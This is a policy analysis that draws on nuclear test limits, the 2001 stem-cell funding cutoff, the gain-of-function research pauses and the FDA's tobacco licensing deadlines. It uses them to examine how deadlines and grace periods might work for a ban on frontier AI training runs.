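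Converting a part-trained model might mean retraining it for a narrow task, such as predicting the structure of proteins, and removing its general abilities. This would recover some of the money spent. But it could be easier to undo than converting a battleship into a carrier, which uses up the hull and would take years of visible work to reverse. A developer that retrains a checkpoint still has the original file unless it has to give up every copy, and further training might restore the removed abilities. The developer could also keep a copy if it handed the checkpoint to a joint project. In either case, the authority would have to control the chips needed to resume the original run.

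## Nuclear test limits with delayed and backdated cutoffs

At the Washington conference, governments argued over how finished a battleship was. A nuclear explosion is easier to date, because it happens in an instant and distant seismic stations can record it. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore agree on a limit that started on a set date. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 3 July 1974, they agreed to hold no underground weapon test above 150 kilotons "beginning March 31, 1976", according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons. Both countries could keep testing above the limit for almost twenty-one months after signing the treaty.

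### Why the limit began later

Ernest Graves, a general at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed American warheads, helped prepare the treaty. He recalled in *Ernest Graves* that his side "insisted" on eighteen months before the limit applied, so that it could complete programmes that needed high-yield tests, and that it obtained extra money for them. He said the testers had difficulty finishing the work, but he judged the effort a success overall.

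The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) had proposed an even later start, no earlier than July 1976, with no moratorium before then. It also suggested a temporary quota of five tests a year above the threshold. The final treaty had no quota, so it allowed unlimited large tests until the deadline and none afterwards.

The two foreign ministers haggled over the date. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Andrei Gromyko proposes 1 January 1976, which Henry Kissinger calls "Impossible". Gromyko then proposes 1 March, Kissinger replies with 15 April as the "realistic figure", and they agree on 31 March. The State Department's *Editorial Note* cites a report from March 1974 that Soviet officials, too, were considering a delay, in the form of a complete test ban that would take effect "sometime ahead".

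Both governments observed the limit from the date set in the treaty without waiting for ratification, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. On the day the limit began, the White House explained in its *Notice to the Press* (1976) that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate until the two countries had agreed on rules for peaceful explosions, such as those used to dig canals. States that signed a training ban could likewise observe it from a date set in its text, which would close the gap between signature and entry into force that the Washington treaty left open.

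A device used for a peaceful nuclear explosion could also serve as a weapon, so the negotiators classified explosions by place. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), any underground explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapon test, and peaceful ones had to happen elsewhere. A licensing authority could similarly treat every large AI run in certain data centres as frontier training, whatever purpose the developer declared.

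### Money for tests before the deadline

Two weeks after the signing, Hoffman reported in *Testing may increase* (Associated Press) that most Pentagon research specialists were satisfied with the time they had. "We can do what we want to do in that time frame," one official told him. Hoffman thought they were probably confident because they expected testing to speed up. The weapons in development included a 400-kiloton warhead for the Minuteman missile, about twice as powerful as the existing one and too large to test at full yield after March 1976.

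In September the AEC asked Congress for $55 million to speed up testing. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 16609 AEC Supplemental Appropriations Authorization Bill* (1974) contains the request and the replies to it. The AEC wanted to finish weapons already approved for development, check the reliability of one stockpiled weapon and study technology that might become important. The congressional committee that examined the request described several of the high-yield tests as additional and previously unplanned. To hold down the cost, the AEC had to delay or cancel some smaller tests.

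Senator Edward Kennedy opposed the acceleration, and Congress granted $22.25 million, less than half the request. The AEC's chairman wrote that this would pay only for the "very highest priority" programmes that needed large tests before the deadline. By withholding money, Congress limited the rush without changing the date. It could not do the same to an AI developer that pays for its own training runs, although a government could ration chips during a grace period.

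### What the test counts show

The number of American tests barely changed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) counts 24 in 1973, 22 in each of the next two years and 20 in 1976, not including tests held jointly with Britain. The rush doesn't show in these totals because large tests were replacing small ones. The same list mentions "a series of high-yield tests" in March 1976, the last month before the limit. Officials introduced two new yield bands that month, 200 to 500 kilotons and 500 to 1,000 kilotons, to describe these tests.

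A government that counted training runs in the months before a ban could make the same mistake. Developers with a fixed number of chips would drop small runs to make room for large ones, so the number of runs might fall while the largest ones grew. The authority would need to record the compute used in each run.

In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the treaty, reports seven American and eighteen Soviet tests above 150 kilotons in the years before it, from 1969 to 1973, or 1.4 and 3.6 a year. He took the American figure from a newspaper and the Soviet one from official data. The official American list does not allow an exact count for those years because it gives most yields as ranges, and one of these, 20 to 200 kilotons, includes the 150-kiloton limit.

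Five-year totals show the change in size more clearly. The Soviet figures below come from the Atomic Archive table *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, and the American ones come from the Department of Energy.

| Measure | 1971–75 | 1976–80 |
|---|---|---|
| American tests, excluding joint tests with Britain | 119 | 88 |
| Soviet tests, including peaceful explosions | 104 | 131 |
| Total Soviet yield | 21,212 kilotons | 4,792 kilotons |
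| Average Soviet yield | 204 kilotons | 37 kilotons |
| Largest Soviet yield | 4,000 kilotons | 180 kilotons |

After the limit took effect, the Soviet Union held more tests but released less than a quarter as much energy as before. The fall in energy is a little larger than the table shows, because the second column includes the first three months of 1976, before the limit applied.

These totals do not show whether the Soviet Union rushed to test between 1974 and 1976. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the largest Soviet underground test, of about 4.2 megatons (4,200 kilotons), took place in September 1973. That was almost ten months before the signing, and the test accounts for about a fifth of the yield in the first column. The paper places the peak of large underground testing at Novaya Zemlya, the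 Soviet Arctic site, in the early 1970s. It also describes six tests in deep shafts at the southern end of the site between 1972 and 1975, with none there afterwards. At least two of the six fell in the interval, one in November 1974 and the last in 1975. The Soviet Union may have been using the site while it still could, or the programme may have been ending anyway.

### How uncertain the yields are

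Russia still kept the exact yields of most Soviet tests secret when Khalturin and colleagues wrote. The official Russian list gives yields in ranges, with a boundary at 150 kilotons, so readers can tell whether each test was above or below the limit. Other countries had to estimate yields from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the rock. According to Timerbaev, explosions in the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, produced stronger signals than equal explosions in Nevada. This led Americans to suspect breaches. Between 1976 and early 1985, the United States sent Moscow thirteen inquiries about tests that might have exceeded the limit, and the Soviet Union sent Washington eight.

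The treaty required each side to disclose the yields of a few explosions so that the other could calibrate its instruments. FAS (1974) objected that the Americans could not check these figures, and that a Soviet test declared at 150 kilotons could really have been 300.

Even close measurement did not end the disagreements. In 1988 each country let the other's experts measure an explosion at its test site. Timerbaev repeats a statement by Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the work, that the American explosion reached 180 kilotons, but the Department of Energy lists it at 100 to 150. The Atomic Archive table also calls for caution, because its maximum for 1981–85 is 880 kilotons, almost six times the limit.

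These errors matter most for tests near 150 kilotons and could not hide a return to megaton testing. An inspector who estimated the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use would have a similar problem with runs just above the legal limit, but a run at a hundred times the limit would be much harder to disguise.

### The surge before the 1958 moratorium

An earlier halt gives a clearer measurement because it covered tests of every size, so the tests can be counted without knowing their yields. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same.

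The United States held 32 tests in 1957, or 2.7 a month, by the Department of Energy's count. In the ten months of 1958 before the halt it held 77, or 7.7 a month. Thirty-seven of these were part of Operation Hardtack II, a series in Nevada that ran for seven weeks from 12 September to 30 October, or about 23 tests a month. The other 40 took place earlier in the year, at just under five a month.

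The count overstates weapons development, since the official list includes safety experiments and explosions with little or no yield. Some of the tests may also have been planned for that autumn anyway. But the rate rose almost fivefold within weeks of the announcement, and a jump that large is hard to explain without the deadline. Ten weeks' notice was enough for testers who already had devices and a working site to speed up testing. AI developers with data and chips ready could likewise start many small runs in ten weeks, even if they could not finish a new frontier model.

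The end of the moratorium brought a larger surge. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and held 56 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya in sixteen months, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. Soviet tests released 285 megatons in four decades, 220 of them in 1961 and 1962. The United States held no tests in 1959 or 1960, ten in 1961 and 96 in 1962. This resembles Finke's concern that developers will use a pause to prepare for its end. Counting tests only through 1960 would make the moratorium look much more effective than it was.

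### Deadlines, development plans and political signals

In 1974–76 the United States tested weapons it was already developing, and it tested them then because of the deadline. It is less clear whether the delay led to tests that would otherwise never have happened. The committee described some tests as previously unplanned, which suggests that it did, but the AEC might have held them in later years if there had been no treaty. To find out, historians would need the test schedule from before the negotiations.

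FAS argued in 1974 that the limit mostly ruled out tests neither side had intended to hold. Timerbaev agrees that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads. If so, the delay did limited harm because few large designs still needed testing. Frontier AI differs because developers usually have a larger model planned.

Political motives explain the treaty better than they explain the tests. In another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tells President Nixon that a quick agreement would give him "a very strong position in public opinion". Both countries tested about a week after the signing, but the timing is weak evidence of a show of resolve, because underground tests take long preparation and both governments had probably scheduled theirs before the summit. Tests also make poor signals when governments keep the yields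 secret. The 50-megaton Soviet explosion of October 1961 is more plausible as a signal, because nobody could overlook it.

The delay also set a precedent. In 1977 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that the start date of a complete test ban should allow "the completion of testing for key systems" (Joint Chiefs of Staff chronology, 1980). Kaplow points out that people expect relief where governments usually grant it, and this applies to armed services as well as firms.

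### A cutoff that had already passed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a backdated cutoff. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 but defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a government that hurried to test in 1968 would not have gained that status. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

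Backdating took nothing from any country in this case because no sixth country had tested in the eighteen months before the treaty opened. A training ban with an equally old cutoff would stop almost every frontier run under way, including runs that began before anyone had proposed the ban. A cutoff at the moment of announcement, which the United States later used for stem-cell research, would spare those runs and still leave developers little time to start new ones in response.

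The definition was also easy to apply because other states could detect a nuclear explosion, and an untested bomb did not count. A backdated AI cutoff would instead depend on existing registers like the European Commission's.

After the cutoff, a state could no longer gain legal status as a nuclear-weapon state by testing, but a bomb still offered security and prestige. India tested a device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. Under the treaty's definition, India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it never has. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The treaty still recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states.

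The same fixed list has caused lasting resentment. India has long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because a state's rights under it depend on what the state had done by a certain date, and nothing it does later can change them. In 1974 FAS listed twenty countries that had signed the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests but not the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. It compared the superpowers to a smoker who lectures children about smoking, and predicted that other countries would see the threshold treaty as "a complete and cynical fraud". The delayed start made this resentment easier to understand, since it gave the two superpowers time to finish their large tests while they asked others never to test at all.

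Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament in return for their status, but the treaty set no deadline for results. It was originally due to last 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so the five states' privilege has no end date. If an AI agreement reserved frontier training for a few founding states, other states could object to a similarly open-ended privilege. The drafters could give the privilege an expiry date or let later members join the international project on equal terms. Otherwise, excluded states would have a reason to stay outside the agreement.

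## Stem-cell lines and virus research already under way

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. President George W. Bush set the cutoff for federal funding of human embryonic stem-cell research at the moment of his own announcement. In a televised speech that began at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 9 August 2001, he said the government would pay for the research, but only on cells whose extraction from the embryo had already begun.

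Scientists take embryonic stem cells from a blastocyst, an embryo a few days old, which destroys the embryo. The cells can develop into any tissue of the body. If they keep dividing in the laboratory, they form a "line", which researchers can copy and share. Bush did not want to pay for the destruction of embryos, but he accepted research on cells from embryos that had already been destroyed. In a radio address printed in the papers of the Administration of George W. Bush (2001), he described the existing lines as ones "where the life and death decision has already been made".

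A test based on when work started suits Bush's reasoning, because the harm that troubled him came at the first step and finishing the work did no further damage. In a training run, by contrast, the danger comes at the end, with the capable model, so a rule that protects every run begun before the cutoff would let the harmful part go ahead.

### From 78 derivations to 21 usable lines

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put the number of existing lines at "more than 60". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then asked laboratories what they had. In its update of 27 August, NIH (2001) listed 64 derivations, each an extraction of cells from a separate embryo, at ten laboratories in five countries. The laboratories reported that the cells were viable and would grow again after freezing. NIH warned that some derivations were at an early stage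 and might not be available immediately.

The official registry opened in November with 72 lines at 11 institutions. BioCentury's *NIH posts stem cell registry* (2001) reported that some had never become viable lines and might never do so. Agres's *News Notes* reported that the Wisconsin foundation that held the main American patent had listed five lines, only one of which was ready to distribute. The head of the NIH's stem-cell task force later admitted to Agres, in *Coming clean on stem cells*, that listing 71 lines "probably was misleading", because scientists took it to mean that they could order them.

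By January 2009 the NIH table of eligible cells had 78 derivations, and researchers could obtain lines from 21 of them.

| Outcome by January 2009 | Derivations |
|---|---|
| Line available to researchers | 21 |
| Cells failed to grow | 16 |
| Donor withdrew the cells | 1 |
| Line lost its eligibility | 1 |
| No line available, no reason listed | 39 |

All 16 failures had happened by July 2004, when a government *Fact Sheet* gave the same number. Some of the 39 unexplained cases may have been biological failures that nobody recorded. Ownership may explain others, since a scientist told HeraldNet in August 2001 that companies held rights to some lines and would not share them on terms universities could accept.

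To enter the registry, a laboratory signed an assurance that it had started the derivation before 9 p.m. on 9 August 2001. The NIH had little means of checking these claims. Thirteen of the 78 derivations came from four organisations, one in California and three in Seoul, that were missing from the August 2001 list. None of the thirteen was available in 2009, though that does not make the claims about them false.

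If an AI authority accepted signed start dates, its register would probably also include training runs that had started in name only. These would do more harm than stem-cell derivations that never grow, which are useless to everyone, because a nominal run could entitle its developer to train a frontier model later.

### Hours of notice

Laboratories had no time to react to the terms. The White House told reporters only that morning that Bush would speak in the evening, according to PBS NewsHour's *President to Announce Stem Cell Decision* (2001). Laboratories did know that a decision was coming, because Bush had suspended an earlier NIH funding plan soon after taking office and ordered a review, according to California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*. But to act before the cutoff, a laboratory would have had to guess that eligibility would depend on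 a date.

Bush had little choice about timing, given the policy's purpose. If he had announced a cutoff a month ahead, laboratories could have destroyed more embryos to create more eligible lines, and federal policy would have encouraged the destruction he refused to fund.

Because the cutoff came as a surprise, the government fixed the set of eligible lines before anyone had inspected them. At a Senate hearing the following month, Senator Arlen Specter complained that "we know very little" about the quality of the lines, their owners' willingness to share them or the effects of contamination with mouse cells. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, replied that only basic research could answer such questions and that Bush would not reconsider the date (Psychiatric News' *Thompson Forced to Defend President's Stem-Cell Decision*). Thompson had already ruled out changes even if research ran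 into unexpected problems. Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, was less firm in California Healthline's *Bush Will Block 'Any Efforts' to Expand Federal Funding*.

Thompson's firmness made some sense, because laboratories would have had a reason to keep deriving new lines if they had expected the government to add them whenever the stock ran short. But his firmness also meant that the error in the original count lasted as long as the policy did.

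### Research on a fixed stock

Federally funded research continued on the usable lines. Laboratories had received more than 400 shipments by February 2004, and the White House later put the total above 700 in a fact sheet reprinted by the American Presidency Project. The White House also stressed in the fact sheet that there was "no ban" on embryonic stem-cell research. Scientists can copy a line repeatedly, so 21 lines could supply many laboratories.

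These figures come from an administration defending its own policy, and they count deliveries rather than discoveries. They cannot show what American scientists would have done with newer lines. Some scientists had worried from the start that the existing cells were not genetically diverse enough.

The NIH abandoned the date test in guidelines that took effect on 7 July 2009. Since then it has reviewed each line on its merits, including how the donors consented, and its instructions require approval for the old lines too. The NIH registry held 200 eligible lines by February 2013, more than double the 78 derivations eligible in January 2009, and the Biophysical Society counted 388 by June 2017. These figures are for eligible lines, which are not always available, as the earlier registry had shown.

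The ageing of the permitted stem-cell lines was a drawback of the policy, but a government that banned frontier training might want its permitted models to fall behind, since they would become less useful each year for building something more dangerous. It would still need to know what those models could do. Bush's officials overestimated how many usable cell lines they had, and the corresponding mistake in AI would be to underestimate what a permitted model could do.

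### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

The American government took another approach to work in progress on 17 October 2014, when it paused funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus or other agent a new or stronger property, often to learn how it might evolve. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. Accidents at federal laboratories earlier that year had prompted the government to reassess the risks.

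The rules for unfinished work depended on how the government paid for it. In answers issued that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it would release no new money for experiments within the definition. It had stopped current work under contracts, but asked only for a "voluntary pause" in current work under grants. This may be because contracts generally give an agency more control over the work than grants do.

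The voluntary pause was not entirely optional in practice. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), which lifted the restrictions three years later, described them as a pause on "new or continuation funding". A scientist with a grant could therefore carry on with the money in hand but could not count on the next instalment. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran one of the best-known influenza laboratories, said in NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about experiments under way.

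An AI authority could copy this arrangement if it controlled something a run uses in instalments, such as time on licensed chips. It could let developers use up their current allocation, then refuse to renew it. A run close to completion would probably finish within its current allocation, so the allocations would have to be short.

### Which projects resumed, and why

The NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects, asking them to judge whether the pause applied to their work. The final number of projects was 21, and ten of them received exceptions, five for work on influenza and five for work on MERS, according to a New York Times count cited by TheBlaze (2017).

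Some MERS researchers had permission to resume within two months. They had been adapting the virus to make mice ill so that they could test vaccines and drugs on them (NPR report carried by KRCU, 2014). The researchers argued that their changes endangered only mice. Thomas Inglesby, a health-security expert who had criticised earlier work on modified viruses, agreed that these experiments did not aim to make MERS more contagious in people, and called it "reasonable and prudent" to let them resume. Some bird flu experiments were still on hold when Clinical Leader (2014) reported his remarks at the end of December.

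These arguments did not match the formal test, which let the head of the funding agency grant an exception only by finding in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Inglesby argued that the experiments were fairly safe, which is a reason to leave them outside the pause altogether. An authority reviewing training runs would need to assess urgency and safety separately, because a developer might show that the country urgently needs its model for cyber defence without showing that the model is safe to finish.

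A project that was 90 per cent complete had no better claim to an exception than one that had just started, so researchers gained nothing by working faster. They did have an incentive to describe their research as urgent, or as something other than gain-of-function work.

The second route was to decide that the pause did not cover the work, so that it needed no exception. In 2016 NIH staff flagged a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that planned to combine parts of bat coronaviruses with MERS and test whether the results could infect animal and human cells. An internal committee decided that the pause did not cover the experiments. Emails about the decision appear in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know. This advocacy group campaigns against such research, so its account of the motives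 needs caution. But the episode shows how much depends on who applies the definition, which in this case was a committee within the agency funding the research.

The government intended its policy review to take 12 months, but the pause on projects without an exception lasted 38. On 19 December 2017 officials replaced it with a system in which a panel weighs each proposal's benefits against its risks. They had still not decided what to do with a handful of the influenza and MERS studies stopped in 2014, according to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, a report from the journal Science reproduced by UW–Madison. Three years would use up most of a typical research grant, so for those teams the pause had much the same effect as cancellation.

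A training run would survive a pause better, because the developer keeps its checkpoint. A two-month delay would do the developer little harm if it could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. After three years, rivals' methods would probably have made the checkpoint obsolete, unless the ban had held everyone else back too.

### The 2025 suspensions

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 covered more research than the 2014 pause and allowed less discretion. It applied to "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the pause had named three kinds of virus. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* told everyone with an NIH award to look for such work and identify safe ways to halt it. On 18 June, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous projects in "countries of concern" or places with poor oversight and suspend all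 the others, so stopping was no longer voluntary for grant holders.

The NIH suspended more than 40 awards that summer. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. The NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. In July, 40 organisations signed a letter from ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, objecting that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests. Critics found the tuberculosis suspensions especially odd because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

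The suspended scientists could not apply for release under the new rules because the government had not issued any. The order had set deadlines for a replacement policy, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the government had missed them. The delay frustrated people on both sides. A geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, and who wanted stricter limits, told the magazine that he was disappointed.

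The policy finally appeared in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Research that might produce such an outcome can receive money only after an independent board concludes that it isn't prohibited. The board should normally decide within 90 days. Unlike the 2014 procedure, the policy separates the reviewers from the funding agencies.

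Existing suspensions were to continue until the board existed and each agency had issued guidance. The policy gives two deadlines for that guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline and states that flagged projects can then go to review. In September, Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reported that 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. That is close to the original total, which suggests few had resumed. The NIH appears not to have issued its guidance by early December, about seventeen months after the suspensions.

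Two details of the 2026 policy would be useful in a training ban. The first is its definition of "potential", which covers outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood" but not those they consider highly unlikely. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and its sponsors' account of it includes no such lower limit. The second detail is that, throughout a project, a scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours if an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research. A developer finishing an exempt run could have the same duty whenever a checkpoint showed a prohibited ability.

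Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, still thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials interpreted it.

### A fixed list or individual release

| | Stem cells, 2001 | Viruses, 2014 | Infectious agents and toxins, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of work under way | Eligible if derivation had started by the announcement | Contracts stopped, grant holders asked to pause | Suspended, or ended in some foreign countries |
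| Cases covered | 78 derivations | 21 projects | More than 40 projects |
| Known to have gone ahead | 21 available lines | 10 projects | Few, if any, by September 2026 |
| Time to a decision | None | About two months for some, over three years for others | Over a year and still waiting |

The stem-cell list took almost no work to administer. Officials did not have to compare lines, so laboratories had nothing to lobby for, and everyone knew the rule the evening it was announced. But a line on the list stayed eligible even if it was useless, and better lines derived later could never qualify.

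Releasing projects individually can correct such mistakes if someone is ready to decide. In 2014 the government had an exception procedure within weeks of the pause, and it handled 21 projects. In 2025 the government stopped the work first and spent more than a year designing the review. There may be no more frontier training runs under way at one time than there were virus projects in 2014, so reviewing each one is practical. The authority would need reviewers and criteria in place on the first day, and a default for runs they had not yet reviewed. All three American policies on virus research kept projects stopped while they awaited a decision, whereas the tobacco rules let products with pending applications stay on sale.

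### Federal money and private work

None of these measures outlawed the research itself. After Bush's 2001 speech, companies could still derive new stem-cell lines, and universities could study them with private money. In 2014 the government asked privately funded scientists to join its pause but could not compel them to. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will consider what to do about private work.

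The government has nevertheless used its funding to oversee research it does not pay for. Any institution that receives federal money for life sciences must now check all its research in the field, including work that others fund, and report the risky projects every year. An institution that breaches the policy can lose federal research money for up to five years, which is a serious threat to a university that depends on grants. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training runs, so the nearest equivalent would be to exclude them from government contracts, and a company might decide that its next model was worth more than those contracts.

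Private funding also made the 2001 cutoff less severe, because a laboratory that missed it could keep its new line and look for another sponsor. A training ban would leave a developer that missed its cutoff with no such alternative.

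## Tobacco products sold while their licence applications were pending

Unlike scientists with suspended virus projects, American tobacco companies have often been able to carry on until the regulator refuses permission.

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 bans the sale of new tobacco products without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* defines a product as new if it was not commercially on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007. Older products need no authorisation, and their exemption has no end date. The Act became law in June 2009, more than two years after the cutoff, so no company could respond to it by launching a product in time to be exempt.

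The exemption covers only the product as it was in 2007. Any later change to its design, ingredients or nicotine delivery makes it a new product. This is far stricter than the EU's rule for old AI models, but it also applies to improvements. Many of the reports companies later filed were for cigarettes whose only change was paper that met fire-safety standards.

A company can seek authorisation in two main ways. In a full application, it must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start. The FDA has 180 days to decide. The easier way is to report that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in February 2007, meaning that any differences raise no new questions of public health. The Act sets no deadline for deciding on these reports.

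### Products launched between 2007 and 2011

Congress made a separate rule for products launched after the 2007 cutoff but before 22 March 2011, which was 21 months after the Act became law. A company that filed an equivalence report by that date could keep selling its product unless the FDA found that the product was not equivalent. The FDA calls these reports "provisional". Companies needed clearance before selling any later product.

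*New Tobacco Products* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,165 provisional reports. The FDA received 3,115 of them in the last three weeks before the deadline and only 50 before that. The FDA (2018) later put the total at nearly 3,600.

These figures show that companies rushed to file, but not whether they rushed to launch products. Companies had a reason to launch before the deadline, because a product already on sale could stay there during the review. Checking whether they did would require launch dates, and the FDA said in 2018 that some products might not have been on sale in the qualifying period. Companies also had an innocent reason to file late, since the agency announced its guidance on what to submit only on 6 January 2011, eleven weeks before the deadline (FDA (2011)).

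The FDA took years to reach decisions. For most reports, it needed more than eighteen months just to check that it had jurisdiction and that the report was complete. It made its first six decisions in June 2013, none of them on a provisional report. Its tobacco centre was new and had to hire and train scientists, but it did not lack money. By late 2012, the FDA had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in industry fees.

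The agency began scientific review of the reports on unsold products in March 2012 and of the provisional reports, which covered products already in use, in May 2013. This order made sense commercially, because only the companies waiting to launch were losing sales, but it made less sense for public health, because people were already using the provisional products. By March 2018 the agency's progress on the two groups differed widely.

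| Equivalence reports by March 2018 | Provisional: on sale during review | Regular: off the market until cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Nearly 3,600 | More than 2,500 |
| Cleared | 107 | 601 |
| Found not equivalent | 84 | 202 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 847 | Nearly 900 |
| Share resolved | About 30 per cent | 93 per cent |

In April 2018 the FDA stopped reviewing about 1,500 of the remaining provisional reports, which it judged less likely to raise new health questions. Companies could keep selling those products, so their temporary permission became open-ended even though the FDA had not decided whether the products met the legal test.

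The FDA did usefully bar companies from citing any of these 1,500 products as the older product to which a new one is equivalent. An AI authority might also license a model quickly by comparison, if it is no more capable than one already in wide use. Shavell's case for exemptions is strongest for such models. But the authority would need to rule out comparisons with models that had stayed in use only because nobody had reviewed them, or developers could use each unreviewed model to get the next one licensed.

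Slow review kept products that had missed the deadline off the market, because they could not be sold without a decision. The title of FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Very Very Long Delay the Same Thing* (2013) suggests that a long enough delay amounts to a ban on such products. The backlog therefore protected companies already in the market from newer competitors.

### E-cigarettes and the moving deadline

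The 2009 Act at first covered only cigarettes, loose tobacco for cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. In May 2016 the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes, cigars, pipe tobacco and hookah, about 25,000 products. As *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2019) recounts, the extension took effect on 8 August 2016, but the cutoff for old products was still February 2007 and the Act had no grace period for products added later. By the FDA's own account, all the newly covered products on sale that day were immediately in breach.

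The FDA responded by promising to hold off enforcing the law against products on sale on 8 August 2016. It gave companies up to two years to apply and another year to get a decision. Then it changed the dates twice, and a court changed them again. The table shows the deadlines for full applications for e-cigarettes.

| Source of the deadline | Apply by | Sale allowed after applying |
|---|---|---|
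| FDA rule, May 2016 | 8 August 2018 | 12 months |
| FDA guidance, May 2017 | 8 November 2018 | 12 months |
| FDA guidance, August 2017 | 8 August 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Court order, July 2019 | 12 May 2020 | Up to a year |
| Court extension, 2020 | 9 September 2020 | Up to a year |

The August 2017 guidance gave companies the most leeway. It postponed the application deadline by four years and removed the limit on how long a product could stay on sale during the review. Paediatricians and health charities sued. By then teenage vaping was rising, and use among high-school pupils grew by more than 75 per cent between 2017 and 2018. The guidance can't have caused much of that rise, because the earlier timetable would also have kept these products on sale throughout 2018.

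In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm struck down the guidance because the FDA had issued it without public consultation. In a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, he wrote that companies not ready to apply had long known they would have to, so any hardship was "of their own making". This is close to Kaplow's view that people who can see a rule coming should bear the consequences of ignoring it. But the FDA had twice rewarded companies that waited, and one that had paid for studies to meet the 2018 deadline would have gained little from doing so.

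In his July order on the remedy, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), Grimm found "purposeful avoidance" by the industry and a "shockingly low rate of filings". The plaintiffs wanted applications within four months, but he gave companies ten, as the FDA had suggested, and let the agency exempt products case by case for good cause. The ruling, also reported as *Am. Acad. of Pediatrics v. Food & Drug Admin* (2019), set a deadline of 12 May 2020, which the court later extended to 9 September because of COVID-19.

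GAO's *Tobacco Products*, published in September 2026, gives a figure in the millions for products already on the market that the FDA began regulating in 2020. The 2016 estimate was 25,000. Part of the difference may come from how products are counted, because a liquid sold in ten flavours and five nicotine strengths is fifty products under the Act. Companies may also have applied for products they had not been selling in August 2016.

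The FDA missed its 9 September 2021 deadline for finishing its reviews. In April 2022 Grimm ordered it to report every 90 days on its progress with the best-selling brands, according to *District Judge Rules FDA Must Provide Status Reports* (2022) by ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's campaigning arm. The FDA was still sending reports to the court in July 2024, almost four years after the companies' deadline to apply (FDA, 2024).

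### Unauthorised products in 2025 and 2026

The court's year of protection ran out in 2021 for the last products to apply, but the order left later enforcement to the FDA's discretion. Throughout 2025 the agency worked under enforcement priorities it had set in April 2020, and a product without authorisation was illegal whether or not its maker had applied. By May 2026 the FDA had authorised only 45 e-cigarette products and 26 nicotine pouches, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026).

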